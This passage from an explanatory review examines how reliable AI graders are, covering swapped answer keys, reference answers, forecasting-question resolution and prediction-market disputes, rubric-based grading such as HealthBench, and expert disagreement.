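| Swapped | Original | Fail | 85.5% | 91.8% |
| Swapped | Swapped | Pass | 14.0% | 98.8% |

(GPT-4o's first two rows average 97.0 percent, not the 98.5 that the paper gives elsewhere. The difference is too small to matter here.)

With a swapped key, GPT-4o failed about 86 percent of the answers, whether or not they matched the key, so its 49.8 percent accuracy didn't come from guessing. Lee and colleagues attribute the errors to judges relying on their own knowledge over the key. That can't fully explain GPT-4o's results, because a judge that ignored the key would have passed the original answer, which is true. GPT-4o seems to have required an answer to fit both the key and its own knowledge. The explanation works better for another judge, Qwen-2.5-72B, which passed the original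 answer 77 percent of the time even though the key contradicted it.

Other evidence also suggests that the judge's beliefs matter. When Lee and colleagues replaced a key with the judge's own answer, the gap nearly disappeared. The gap was also small for facts that change quickly, where a judge may have weaker beliefs.

The random swaps are a harsh test, since few real answer keys contain answers as absurd as "Joyce John II". With plausible swaps on SciQ, GPT-4o lost 22 points and GPT-5 lost about 1.

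Lee and colleagues conclude that the problem persists as models gain capacity. Their evidence is mostly about model size, and there it gives the conclusion some support. In the Qwen-2.5 family, the gap with random swaps on SciQ grew from 42 points at 7 billion parameters to 58 at 72 billion, though it shrank a little in the Llama 3.1 family. But the conclusion doesn't hold for more capable models in general, since GPT-5's gap was 2 points, against 41 for GPT-4.1.

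Reasoning training may explain part of the difference. The 30-billion-parameter version of Qwen-3 had a gap of 49 points, and its reasoning version had a gap of 14. But at 4 billion parameters, the reasoning version did only slightly better than the ordinary one. Asking a model to reason isn't a substitute for this training. GPT-4o's gap rose to 66 points when the researchers had it explain its thinking before the verdict. Telling it to rely only on the key brought the gap down to 34.

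GPT-5 came out in August 2025, so I'd guess most judges built on current frontier models follow answer keys fairly well. But many graders use smaller, cheaper models. Anyone can check a judge by swapping a few dozen keys for different answers and seeing whether its grades change to match.

### When a reference helps

Showing the judge a reference answer doesn't always help. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (October 2026), Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak gave one judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, the same outputs with different accompanying material. They measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of faulty outputs the judge flags and the share of good outputs it leaves alone. Guessing at random would score 0.5 on average.

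| Shown to the judge | Short answers to questions | News summaries |
|---|---|---|
| No reference or source | 0.645 | 0.565 |
| Reference answer or summary | 0.919 | 0.552 |
| Source text | 0.852 | 0.769 |
| Source article and reference summary | – | 0.618 |

On questions with a single correct answer, the reference helped the judge even more than the source text did. Kumar and colleagues point out that this is partly because a correct answer repeats the reference, which makes it easy to recognize. The reference raised the share of wrong answers the judge caught only slightly, from 85.0 to 88.2 percent. About three quarters of its advantage over the source text came from the judge marking fewer correct answers as wrong.

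The 0.645 is also a weak baseline. In that condition, the judge received both the question and the answer and flagged 54 percent of the correct answers. When it received the answer without the question, it flagged only 20 percent, and balanced accuracy rose to about 0.79. Kumar and colleagues suspect that the question led the judge to generate its own answer and grade against that, as Lee's judges seem to have done. The two prompts also differed in wording, so this explanation is only a guess.

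For summaries, the reference didn't help the judge when used alone, and it made the judge's decisions worse when added to the article. Good summaries of the same news story can include different facts. Suppose an article gives both the date and the cost of a bridge repair, and the reference summary mentions only the date. A model's summary that mentions the cost is accurate, but nothing in the reference supports it. The judge wrongly flagged 31 percent of accurate sentences when it had only the article, and 70 percent when it also had the reference.

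The judge's task was to find factual errors, and the article is the right evidence for that. A reference summary might work better for checking whether a summary had left out something important. The results also come from one judge and one collection of summaries, and the question-answering test was exploratory, though two repeats gave almost the same numbers.

### If the judge is right and the key is wrong

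Lee and colleagues count any departure from the key as a judge error, which is fair if the judge's only job is matching. But their swapped keys are wrong, so GPT-4o was factually right to reject "Joyce John II". Would a judge like that also prevent scoring errors when a benchmark's own key is wrong?

GPT-4o's judgment only partly corrects for wrong keys. In the earlier example with 500 badly keyed questions, Model A gives the true answer to 485 and Model B matches the wrong key on all 500. I use the verdicts on plausible swaps because real errors in keys tend to be plausible. GPT-4o passed true answers against a wrong key 6.3 percent of the time and answers that matched the wrong key 60.5 percent of the time. At those rates, A gets credit on about 31 questions and B on about 303. GPT-5 follows keys more closely, so it would give A credit on about 17 and B on about 499. GPT-4o's departures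 from the key take away much of the credit B doesn't deserve but restore almost none of the credit A does deserve, so B would still come out ahead overall.

This also assumes that the judge can answer the question correctly. On 1,000 questions from the NQ-Open dataset, GPT-4o's own answer disagreed with the original key 327 times. Some of those keys may be outdated or worded differently, but it would be surprising if most were wrong. When Berriche and colleagues examined contested cybersecurity questions, the models were wrong nearly three times as often as the key. A judge that overrides the key whenever its own answer differs would probably add more errors than it removes.

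Disagreements between the judge and the key are still worth recording. The judge can grade by the key and separately report that the key seems wrong, which keeps the score reproducible and produces a list of keys to check. The two language models that regraded responses for Xu and colleagues also found three questions with wrong keys.

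## What happens when a named outside source is silent, late or contested?

A forecasting question has no answer key when its author writes it, because the event hasn't happened yet. The author has to name a source that will supply the answer later, and that source may publish late, change its figures or shut down. Any benchmark that relies on outside data can have this problem, but it is more common with forecasting questions.

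Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, give an example: will coal's share of US electricity generation in October 2025 be at least 16.00 percent, according to the *Electric Power Monthly*? The Energy Information Administration (EIA), a US government agency, publishes that report, which is the question's resolution source. The resolution criteria are the written conditions under which the question resolves yes or no. A deadline limits how long the grader, here called the resolver, waits for the event or the data. A fallback source takes over if the main one fails. If nothing can settle the question, the resolver voids it, and nobody's forecast on it counts. (Metaculus, a forecasting platform, calls this annulment.)

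### One question, three sets of rules

To see how much these details matter, consider three ways the author could write the criteria for the coal question. The wording and all the figures are made up.

- **Strict source:** Use the first edition of the *Electric Power Monthly* that covers October 2025. If EIA hasn't published it by December 31, void the question. Ignore later revisions.
- **Ordered fallbacks:** Use the same first edition, but wait for it until February 28, 2026. If it still isn't out, use EIA's hourly grid data for the month. If those are missing too, void the question.
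- **Resolver discretion:** On March 1, 2026, decide from any credible evidence whether coal's share was at least 16 percent. If the evidence is too weak, void the question.

Now suppose that EIA publishes late, revises its figure, or discontinues the report before it reaches October:

| What happens | Strict source | Ordered fallbacks | Resolver discretion |
|---|---|---|---|
| The report comes out on January 20 and gives 16.03% | Void | Yes | Yes |
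| The report gives 16.03% on time, and EIA revises this to 15.96% in February | Yes | Yes | Probably no |
| The report ends, and the hourly data give 15.9% | Void | No | No or void |

When the report is late, the strict version throws away a perfectly good question over a delay of three weeks. Waiting longer costs little.

After the revision, the strict and fallback versions both still resolve yes, although EIA's best estimate is now below 16 percent. That is an error if the question's author wanted to ask how much of the country's power really came from coal, but not if the author wanted to ask what EIA would first report. Using the first release has the practical advantage that the answer can't change after scoring. A resolver with discretion would probably say yes in January and no in March.

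If EIA discontinues the report, the fallback may give a wrong answer. The hourly data cover only the lower 48 states, so a share of 15.9 percent there could be 16 percent in the national report. Voiding the question removes one item from the test, while scoring against a wrong answer penalizes whoever forecast well. The question writer could accept the fallback only when its figure is at least half a percentage point from the threshold, and otherwise void the question.

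### Automating the questions and the answers

Bosse and colleagues at the forecasting company FutureSearch had AI agents write questions and resolve them. The agents drafted 14,073 questions from 2,500 pieces of text, mostly news articles. Other agents rated every draft, and the team kept only questions with top marks for quality, clarity and how easily an agent could resolve them. After the team removed duplicates, 1,499 questions remained, all due to resolve by the end of 2025.

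In January 2026, three agents running on Gemini 3 Pro looked up each answer. They disagreed on 131 questions, and an agent running on Claude Opus 4.5 broke those ties. An expert forecaster then resolved 100 randomly chosen questions by hand, taking an average of 13 minutes on each. The automated resolver got four of these wrong: it confused yes and no on two and answered two that it should have voided.

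The paper gives the error rate as 4.9 percent instead of 4 because it adjusts for the small sample ((4 + 1) / (100 + 2) = 4.9%). The expert voided three of the 100 questions, or 3.9 percent after the same adjustment, with a plausible range of 1.1 to 8.4 percent. Bosse and colleagues say this matches or beats Metaculus, where people curate the questions and about 8 percent are annulled. "Matches" is the safer claim because 8 percent falls within the range. Their questions also had only about three months to develop problems, while many Metaculus questions stay open for years.

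The three questions were voided because of missing data, not unclear wording. A US government shutdown had stopped data collection for one, and the permitted sources never published the required data for the other two. In a separate review, forecasters rejected 12 of 149 questions (8 percent) as ambiguous or otherwise flawed. These findings are compatible because a loosely worded question can still be easy to resolve if the outcome doesn't depend on the unclear part.

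### Should a resolver be allowed to give up?

The automated resolver voided only 5 of the 1,499 questions. Even if just 1.1 percent needed voiding, it should have voided about 16. All five voids came from Opus 4.5, which saw only the disputed questions, and the Gemini agents alone would have voided none. Bosse and colleagues attribute this to Gemini's tendency to accept search snippets without checking whether the source is admissible. The prompt may have contributed, since it mentions annulment but allows only yes or no as the resolution.

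A resolver that has to answer may also say no just because it found nothing. One question was whether the US Treasury would add at least five Venezuela-related names to a sanctions list. The Gemini agents got it wrong because they took the lack of search results as evidence that the names hadn't been added. The answer was in a database, and agents often have trouble with databases that require them to fill in a search form.

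*CruxBench* (Dai, Piao and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model can write smaller questions whose answers would help with a larger forecast. The resolver, Claude Sonnet 4.6, has to return "not resolvable" if the evidence is indirect, the sources conflict or the date is unclear. It did so for 192 of 2,344 questions, or 8 percent. People checked about 20 questions per model and found that 96.9 percent of the resolver's labels were correct.

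That is close to FutureSearch's accuracy, but the questions and search tools were different, so the two figures can't show which policy is better. The reasons for giving up are more informative. Dai and colleagues examined 50 of the unresolvable questions:

- 25 needed data that the resolver couldn't get, such as one day's revenue from a dashboard that nobody archives.
- 9 had a timing problem, such as official data that came out after the deadline.
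- 16 depended on something hard to observe. One asked whether at least two women would appear on *Time* covers in a given period. Two covers are enough for a yes, but a no requires checking every cover.

A person with the magazine's archive could settle that last question. The resolver works from news articles, so it refuses some questions that other sources could answer. Its refusals are also unevenly split between questions whose answer is yes and those whose answer is no. If a resolver can confirm a yes more easily than a no, dropping the unresolved questions leaves too high a share of yeses in the test, which favors a forecaster that leans toward yes.

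CruxBench keeps such questions and scores them zero. This makes sense because the model under test wrote the question and could otherwise gain by writing vague ones. In an ordinary forecasting test, someone other than the forecaster wrote the question, so voiding it is fairer. *When do prophets profit in prediction markets?* (2026), which tested AI agents that bet on the exchange Kalshi, left out a market because its resolution rule was underspecified. Such exclusions are safest when researchers make them before they know which forecasts would benefit.

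A resolver can also pass hard questions to a person. Kota (2026), in *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution*, had three fairly weak models resolve 1,189 Kalshi questions from the same search results. A vote weighted by confidence was right 83.4 percent of the time. All three models agreed with high confidence on 47 percent of the questions, and accuracy on those was 97.9 percent, so accuracy on the rest was only about 71 percent. Kota would send those remaining questions to people. Having the models debate first reduced accuracy to about 76 percent, because models abandoned correct answers in favor of wrong ones that other models stated confidently.

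### The letter of a question and its intent

Kota treats Kalshi's decisions as the correct answers, but traders sometimes dispute those decisions. On February 28, 2026, an Israeli strike killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Kalshi had a market on when he would be "out", with more than $54 million in trades, according to WYSU's *Prediction market trader 'Magamyman' made $553,000 on death of Iran's supreme leader* (2026). A "yes" contract normally pays $1 if the event happens. Kalshi instead settled the market at its last price before his death, which was 39.5 cents according to The Defiant's *Kalshi Faces Backlash Over Khamenei Market Resolution*.

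Kalshi pointed to its rules, under which a market settles at the last traded price if a leader leaves solely because of death. US law prohibits trading on death and war. Kalshi's chief executive, Tarek Mansour, said the rules were meant to keep people from profiting from death. The company also refunded its fees.

The traders argued that the market was about whether Khamenei would be out, and that he was. They also complained that Kalshi had promoted the market heavily for days while the exception was in the fine print. Fox Business' *Prediction market Kalshi sued over $54M Iranian leader bets* reported that some of them filed a class action for $54 million.

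Kalshi has the stronger case under the written rules, since the clause covers exactly what happened. Intent is less clear, because Kalshi meant to offer a legal market, while many traders took the question at face value. Paying those traders in full would also have been unfair to anyone who had read the clause and traded on it. Kalshi should have fixed this before trading opened by putting "other than by death" in the title.

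Kalshi's rival Polymarket had no such clause, but its traders still ended up in a dispute. Its contract was on whether Khamenei would be out by February 28, the day he died, as judged by "a consensus of credible reporting". According to DeFi Rate's *Kalshi Codifies Death Settlement Rule in CFTC Filing Amid Iran Market Backlash*, traders argued over whether the reports published that day were enough for a consensus. They were still waiting for their money on March 3, according to Bloomberg's *Polymarket Bettors in Limbo as Khamenei’s Time of Death Debated* (2026). Separate deadlines for the event and the reporting would have avoided at least the argument about consensus.

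FutureSearch instructs its resolver to be "extremely literal" and to put the criteria above any reasonable interpretation of the question. A resolver with this prompt would presumably have agreed with Kalshi. Literal resolution is sensible for a forecasting test as long as the forecasters see the full criteria, because they can then know in advance what they are predicting. The drawback is that the score partly measures how carefully a model reads the criteria.

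Reading the rules literally doesn't help when the facts are unclear. Kalshi also had a market on whether the rapper Cardi B would perform at the 2026 Super Bowl halftime show. Its rules counted singing and dancing as a performance, but not background dancing alone. She danced and mouthed the words, and Kalshi said it was unclear whether she was singing, according to CBS News' *Dispute over Cardi B's Super Bowl cameo roils prediction markets*. Kalshi paid 26 cents to "yes" holders and 74 cents to "no" holders. Cohen (2026) reported in *Prop bet chaos as Kalshi calls Cardi B’s Super Bowl cameo* that Polymarket's contract on the same show initially resolved yes, which traders also disputed.

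These payouts matter for AI because researchers reuse market results as answer keys. *Forecast-Dojo* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses the recorded outcomes of 1,568 Polymarket events to score forecasting models and provide feedback for training. A benchmark that uses Kalshi results should leave out the Khamenei and Cardi B markets, or settle them from another source, because a payout of 39.5 or 26 cents doesn't show whether the outcome was yes or no.

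AI models could help settle disputes, but the evidence so far mostly shows that they agree with the existing process. On Polymarket, holders of a cryptocurrency token called UMA vote on disputed results. In *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?*, Wen, Zhou and Huang (2026) had five models with web search judge 259 disputed markets, and the best matched the final outcome 89.6 percent of the time. Some traders distrust these votes, so a model that matches them isn't necessarily right.

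Wen and colleagues also tested whether models could predict from a market's rules whether its outcome would be disputed. The best model was right 57 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. They conclude that clear wording doesn't play a decisive role in preventing disputes, but the result could also mean that these models are bad at noticing unclear wording.

### Wikipedia or the whole web

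People who check factual claims in a model's answers face a similar choice between a fixed source and an open search. FActScore, which Min and colleagues introduced in 2023, splits a model-written biography into short claims and reports the share that Wikipedia supports. ChatGPT scored 58 percent at the time. FActScore wrongly rejects true claims that Wikipedia doesn't mention, which lowers the model's score.

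SAFE, published in 2024 by Wei and colleagues at Google DeepMind and elsewhere, also splits an answer into claims, but then uses a language model to run Google searches on each one. Its ratings matched earlier human labels on 72 percent of about 16,000 claims. The researchers reviewed 100 of the disagreements and judged SAFE correct in 76. But the original labelers had worked from Wikipedia, while the researchers could use the whole internet, so some of SAFE's wins may be due to its broader source rather than better judgment.

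Open search also makes scores harder to reproduce, because the results change over time and can include outdated pages. The verdict on an answer about the number of Saturn's moons would depend on which page the grader found. With a saved copy of Wikipedia, the grader would reach the same verdict every time, even after the copy's number was out of date.

Google DeepMind's FACTS suite, from December 2025, has separate tests for different kinds of factual accuracy. One test supplies a document, and the judge checks whether the answer is grounded in it. Another lets the model search the web but grades its answer against a fixed key.

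## Do rubrics make graders more accurate?

Many requests have no answer key or outside source that could settle whether a response is right. For example, someone who asks a chatbot about chest pain needs advice, and there are many good ways to give it. Test designers often write a rubric for tasks like this.

### From verdicts to a score

HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, is a well-known example. Physicians wrote a separate list of criteria for each of its health conversations. A criterion carries positive points if it describes something a good reply contains, and negative points if it describes an error or a danger. A language model then decides, one criterion at a time, whether the reply meets it. Hisada, Orimo and colleagues (2026), in *JHealthBench-L*, give the formula for a single conversation:

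score = (sum of the points for all criteria met) / (sum of all positive points)

A model's overall score is the average over all conversations, with anything below 0 or above 1 cut off.

The arithmetic can only count what is on the list. Hasanbeig, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *RubricCraft*, have a good example. A user asks an AI agent to add a Total column to one sheet of a sales workbook and to leave the other sheets unchanged. Agent A writes a formula in each row. Agent B works out the same numbers and pastes them in. Agent C writes formulas too, but also restyles a header on another sheet. The points here are made up:

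| Criterion | Points | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The sheet has a Total column | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Each total equals the sum of its row | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| No other sheet is modified | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 or 3 |
| Score | | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.7 or 1.0 |

A and B tie, but if someone later corrects a sales figure, A's total will update while B's will be wrong without warning. Even a careful grader can't break the tie, because no criterion covers this difference. If the designer adds a 3-point criterion that the totals must update, A still scores 1.0 and B drops to 10/13, or 0.77.

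C's score depends on whether restyling a header counts as modifying a sheet. A strict grader puts C below B, although most users would probably prefer an odd-looking header to totals that go out of date.

*Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026), a software framework for rubric grading, allows graded criteria as well as yes-or-no ones, and each level has a value between 0 and 1. A reply at the 0.5 level of a 4-point criterion gets 2 points. The grader can also answer that it can't assess a criterion, and the designer has to decide how to score that answer. When a reply meets criteria worth 7 of 10 points and the grader can't assess the rest, the score is 1.0 if the program drops the other 3 points from the total and 0.7 if it counts them as failed.

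Finer scales are harder to apply. In *Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading* (Deng, Farber and colleagues, 2026), a model graded short science answers, and its accuracy fell from 76 percent with two labels to 57 percent with five. Guessing correctly is also harder with five labels, but kappa, which corrects for chance, fell too, from 0.51 to 0.34. Many of the errors on finer scales are small, though. When Rao and Callison-Burch tested a judge on chatbot replies, it picked the exact level on four graded criteria only 38 to 58 percent of the time, but it was within one level 85 to 93 percent of the time. Being off by one level changes the score less than a wrong yes or no, which shifts it by all of the criterion's points.

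### Graders can agree and still be wrong

Google Research replaced rating scales with a larger number of yes-or-no questions, mainly so that different raters would give the same answers. But graders can agree and still be wrong, for example if they follow the same outdated answer key about Saturn's moons, so researchers also measure accuracy, usually by comparing graders with experts.

Han and Kim (2026), in *Agreement Without Alignment*, tested whether a clearer rubric improves both. They had five LLM judges apply a rubric and found the clauses the judges disagreed on most. Claude Opus 5.5 clarified those clauses without seeing any human ratings, and the judges graded again. As a control, Opus 5.5 also rewrote the same number of other clauses.

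After the targeted rewrite, the judges' agreement with each other on news summaries rose from 0.577 to 0.646 on Krippendorff's alpha, a relative of kappa that works for more than two graders. Their agreement with expert ratings went from 0.501 to 0.494 on Kendall's tau, which measures how similarly two graders rank the same items. That change is well within the noise. Rewriting the other clauses instead hardly changed the judges' agreement with each other. Their agreement with experts was then 0.516, slightly higher than after the targeted rewrite, though that difference could also be chance. On medical replies and chatbot conversations, neither kind of agreement clearly changed.

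Han and Kim think this happens because a vague clause has several possible readings, and the rewrite commits every judge to one of them. The procedure doesn't ensure that this is the reading the experts intended. They suggest using the judges' disagreements to find unclear clauses and a few human labels to decide what the clauses should mean.

*Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles* (2026) reports the reverse: people who graded students' online research disagreed on most of the individual economics criteria but often agreed more on the overall score. Low agreement on single criteria therefore doesn't always make the total useless.

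### RAND's comparison of five methods

Once a designer has a rubric, should the grader apply it all at once or in pieces? Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026), in *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, a report from the research organization RAND, compared five methods:

- **Single rubric:** The model reads the whole rubric and returns one score.
- **Metaprompting:** A model first rewrites the rubric in more detail.
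- **List of items:** The model checks one required item at a time, and a program adds up the results.
- **Criteria decomposition:** A model splits the rubric into weighted subcriteria, which the grader scores separately.
- **DSPy optimization:** A program called DSPy tunes the grading instructions on synthetic examples.

They used four sets of expert-graded outputs: 235 school essays, 596 replies to harmful requests from a benchmark called HarmBench, 48 answers to specialized biology questions, and 70 attempts by AI agents to order DNA through a supplier's software. They measured error as the average distance between the grader's score and the experts' score, as a share of the scale's length. On a scale from 1 to 6, being one point off is an error of 20 percent.

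RAND's main finding is that the single rubric cut error by 9 to 25 percentage points. That reduction came from using stronger grading models, since the baseline graders used the same rubric. The baselines were GPT-4.1 nano for the DNA task and, for HarmBench, Prometheus, an open model that its developers had trained specifically for grading. RAND didn't test any grader without a rubric, so its results don't show whether having one improves accuracy.

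The comparison between methods is more informative, because there the model stays the same. These are the error rates with the rubric whole and with the rubric split into subcriteria:

| Grader | Essays, whole | Essays, split | HarmBench, whole | HarmBench, split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 13.6% | 18.0% | 13.3% | 38.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 13.4% | 13.6% | 9.8% | 23.5% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 12.8% | 14.2% | 11.4% | 21.8% |
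| GPT-4o | 11.9% | 15.5% | 10.5% | 19.6% |
| GPT-4o mini | 12.9% | 16.7% | 14.6% | 25.1% |

Splitting the rubric into subcriteria made every grader less accurate on both datasets, slightly on essays and much more on HarmBench. The large drop on HarmBench may come from how its correct scores were set. Three people voted yes or no on whether each reply had carried out the harmful request, and the correct score was the number of yes votes. If the three usually agreed, most correct scores are 0 or 3, and a weighted sum of subcriteria will often fall in between.

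The subcriteria also came from a model, OpenAI's o4-mini. A person reviewed them and changed nothing, and a program set their weights using synthetic examples. So the result is evidence against having a model split up a rubric, but weaker evidence against detailed criteria that experts write.

The biology questions are a better test of those, because experts had listed between 1 and 22 required items for each question. Checking the items one at a time cut Claude 3.5 Haiku's error from 26.3 to 15.5 percent and helped the two "mini" models a little, but GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o did slightly worse. The test had only 48 answers, and only Haiku's improvement looks clearly larger than chance. Dev and colleagues suggest that smaller models have trouble tracking many criteria at once. Most current graders are stronger than any of these models, so they may gain even less from checking items separately.

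Metaprompting did about as well as the single rubric on essays but much worse on HarmBench, where error rose to about 44 percent for four of the five models and 52 percent for the other. The rewritten rubric probably caused this, since four different models had almost the same error rate.

Other comparisons also fail to show a general advantage for splitting. *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels* (2026) compares judging an answer whole with breaking it into separate claims before checking it against a reference. Judging the answer whole was 7 to 16 points more accurate on one dataset and 2 to 7 points more accurate on another, but breaking it up was at least as accurate on a third. In *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement*, Huynh, Shelby and colleagues (2026) found that examples and added context tended to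 increase agreement between model graders and people, while more complex criteria tended to reduce it.

### The case for detailed criteria

The content of the criteria seems to matter more than their number. Hasanbeig and colleagues compared two rubrics for each of 259 spreadsheet tasks, using GPT-5.6 Sol as the judge. A model wrote the first rubric from the task and the original workbook alone. Their RubricCraft system produced the second by testing a draft rubric on an attempted solution and repairing criteria that missed errors or penalized valid work. The judge passed 42.6 percent of the wrong workbooks with the first rubric and 29.5 percent with the second. It also failed 2.6 percent of the correct workbooks with the first and none with the second.

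RubricCraft had an advantage because it had access to the differences between the correct workbook and the original. The comparison therefore shows what a well-informed rubric can do, but can't isolate the effect of the repairs. Even with the better rubric, more than a quarter of the wrong workbooks passed.

HealthBench offers much more data on expert criteria. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) describes the check on the benchmark's model grader, GPT-4.1. In each of 29,511 cases, at least two physicians judged whether a reply met a criterion. They disagreed in 22.5 percent of the cases. GPT-4.1 agreed with physicians about as often as physicians agreed with each other, and both rates were between 55 and 75 percent.

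GPT-4.1's macro F1 was 0.709, well above the 0.435 that a grader would get by always saying "met". The F1 score for "met" combines the share of the grader's "met" verdicts that are right with the share of the criteria that were really met that it found. Macro F1 averages this with the same calculation for "not met". Physicians chose "met" 77 percent of the time, so a grader that always said "met" would get about 0.87 for "met" and 0 for "not met", which averages to 0.435.

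Newer judges haven't obviously improved on it. Han and Kim used a sample of the same physician judgments to test a panel of five models that included Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5. The panel's majority vote had a macro F1 of 0.681, or 0.619 with HealthBench's official grading prompt. Han and Kim left out cases where physicians had tied and ran the judges with little or no reasoning, so these scores don't mean the newer models are worse. If physicians disagree this often, even a better model may not score much higher.

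Hisada and colleagues got higher figures after two physicians had settled their disagreements in a review. The physicians had judged each reply in 79 HealthBench conversations that the team adapted for Japan. Nine current grader setups scored between 0.795 and 0.851 against the settled verdicts, while the physicians had scored only 0.756 against each other.

That doesn't make the models better graders than a physician. The two physicians agreed on 75.6 percent of the verdicts, and presumably those verdicts stood. On the other 24.4 percent, the review had to side with one of them. So the average physician matched the settled verdict this often:

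0.756 + 0.244 / 2 = 0.878

This is slightly above the best model. The comparison favors the physicians because their verdicts helped determine the settled ones, but the best model graders here are roughly as good as one physician.

None of this shows that the criteria made graders more accurate. To show that, researchers would have to grade the same replies with and without the rubric and compare both sets of grades with an independent measure of quality, such as patient outcomes.

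Expert criteria can be wrong, like answer keys. More than a third of the problems that Hisada and colleagues fixed during their quality checks came from the original HealthBench rubrics and had nothing to do with Japan. One criterion deducted 8 points for good first-aid instructions. Another rubric both gave 7 points for stopping a medication and deducted 10 for it.

Other criteria were correct in only one country. A conversation about chest pain came from Brazil, and its rubric required Brazilian emergency numbers. Claude Opus 5.5 told the Japanese user to call 119, the correct number in Japan. Its reply scored 0.51 with the translated rubric and 0.84 with the adapted one. Across 18 models, the adapted rubrics left the ranking mostly unchanged, so a developer who looked only at the leaderboard would hardly have noticed the problem.

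### What happens when someone damages the answer

A simple way to test a rubric is to make an answer worse on purpose and see whether its score falls. In *RubricRobustness*, Sharma, Kenstler and Liu did this with HealthBench and WildBench, a benchmark of general user requests. They negated sentences, deleted sentences at random, or added irrelevant ones.

Negating sentences lowered scores sharply, with a slope of about −0.38 on HealthBench and −0.55 on WildBench. If the slope is the change in score per share of sentences altered, negating half of an answer's sentences would lower its score by about 0.19 on HealthBench and 0.28 on WildBench. Padding lowered scores much less. The researchers often had to alter more than 35 percent of the sentences before the score fell by a quarter.

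The scoring formula helps explain the difference. Negating a sentence can turn a "met" into a "not met" and may also trigger a penalty. Adding irrelevant text doesn't lower the score unless the rubric has a criterion against it. Deleting a sentence should lower the score only if the answer needed that sentence to meet a criterion, so an answer could lose a useful explanation and keep its full score.

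An unchanged score may also mean that the judge isn't following the criteria. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026) reversed the criteria for 1,000 HealthBench conversations without changing the answers. The judge's verdict should have reversed too, but it did so for only 17 percent of one model's replies and 32 percent of another's. Some of the unchanged verdicts may be correct, because a reply that never mentions a doctor fails both "advises seeing a doctor" and "advises against seeing a doctor". But that probably doesn't account for most of them.

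Negatively worded criteria can cause grading errors even when the judge reads them. One HealthBench criterion is met only if the reply doesn't ask the user for more information. Han and Kim gave Claude Haiku 4.5 a reply made up entirely of such questions. Haiku correctly explained that the reply failed, but recorded the criterion as met. GPT-6 Luna also passed the reply, without an explanation. A designer can catch this problem by grading one obviously good and one obviously bad answer for each criterion before using the rubric.

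### Can a rubric be complete before grading begins?

In 2024, Shankar and colleagues studied people building LLM judges and described a problem they called criteria drift. People need criteria to grade outputs, but they work out those criteria by grading. Someone might start with "the summary is accurate", read twenty summaries, notice that several are accurate but leave out the main finding, and add a criterion about that. The grades they gave before the change don't mean the same thing as the ones they give after it.

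Graders' standards can also shift while the written criteria stay the same. *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers rated research ideas in two waves, with a control idea in both. If a researcher gives the control idea a 7 the first time and a 6 the second, they have probably become stricter, so the paper's correction adds a point to the second-wave ratings. Without a control, a developer could mistake a change in the raters for a change in the AI.

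Later work on rubrics supports the idea that outputs reveal missing criteria. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons*, a 2025 paper that used rubrics as training rewards, found that comparing a model's outputs during training produced criteria missing from the original human-written rubrics, such as one against needlessly long lists. In the RubricCraft experiment, attempts from three different models led to repairs in 29 of the 259 rubrics. Twenty of those had seemed fine when the system checked them against a single model's attempt.

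But revising a rubric after seeing outputs can make it worse. AI reviewers examined 19 of those 20 repairs and judged 11 to be improvements, 4 neutral and 4 harmful. If all the models make the same mistake, for example, the revised rubric may accept it.

For a narrow task like the Total column, a designer could probably list nearly everything that matters after looking at a few varied attempts. For medical advice that seems impossible, because there is no limit to the false things a reply could say. *When Rubrics Fail* (2026) describes a test in which researchers inserted clinical errors into replies to questions from medical benchmarks, including 500 from HealthBench. The existing rubrics missed some serious errors. Criteria aimed at those kinds of error caught more of them, but also flagged the original replies. Those flags may include both false alarms and real errors that nobody had noticed.

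A designer can still finalize a rubric before the grading that counts. The safest way is to collect trial outputs from several models, revise the criteria until new outputs stop exposing gaps, then grade a fresh set with the final version. If a serious gap turns up later, the designer should regrade every model's outputs with the new criterion. Otherwise, the models graded first would have had an easier test. A catch-all criterion such as "contains no other serious error" would cover faults that nobody foresaw, but it leaves the grader to decide what counts as serious.

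## When expert graders disagree, is there a right answer to bind them to?

HealthBench's physicians disagreed on more than a fifth of the cases they graded, although they all applied the same written criteria. A better rubric could settle some disagreements like these, but even the best rubric would leave others unresolved.

### Three causes of disagreement

*Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (Oesterling, Ren and colleagues, 2026) gives three reasons why two people might disagree about whether a chatbot's reply is safe. Its examples come from DICES, a dataset in which 123 people each labeled the same 350 conversations.

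1. One of them slipped. Some DICES graders called a reply unsafe because the user had written something harmful, although the task was to judge the reply alone.
2. The instructions were unclear. Sometimes the chatbot changed the subject instead of refusing or correcting the user. Some graders thought this wasn't good enough, and the instructions didn't settle it.
3. They really do see it differently. In one conversation, the chatbot suggested tea for a cough. College-educated graders tended to call that unsafe, while those with a high-school education or less tended to call it safe.

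The tea example could also be a case of unclear instructions, since whoever wrote them could have specified whether a home remedy counts as medical advice. Oesterling and colleagues admit that the boundary is blurry, because whoever clarifies a rule often has to take a side.

A stricter reference mainly helps when graders disagree because the instructions are unclear. If they disagree because someone made a mistake, the remedy is training or a second grader, and a longer rulebook gives people more to get wrong. If they hold different values, a strict rule can make their verdicts match, but only by having some of them apply a view they don't hold.

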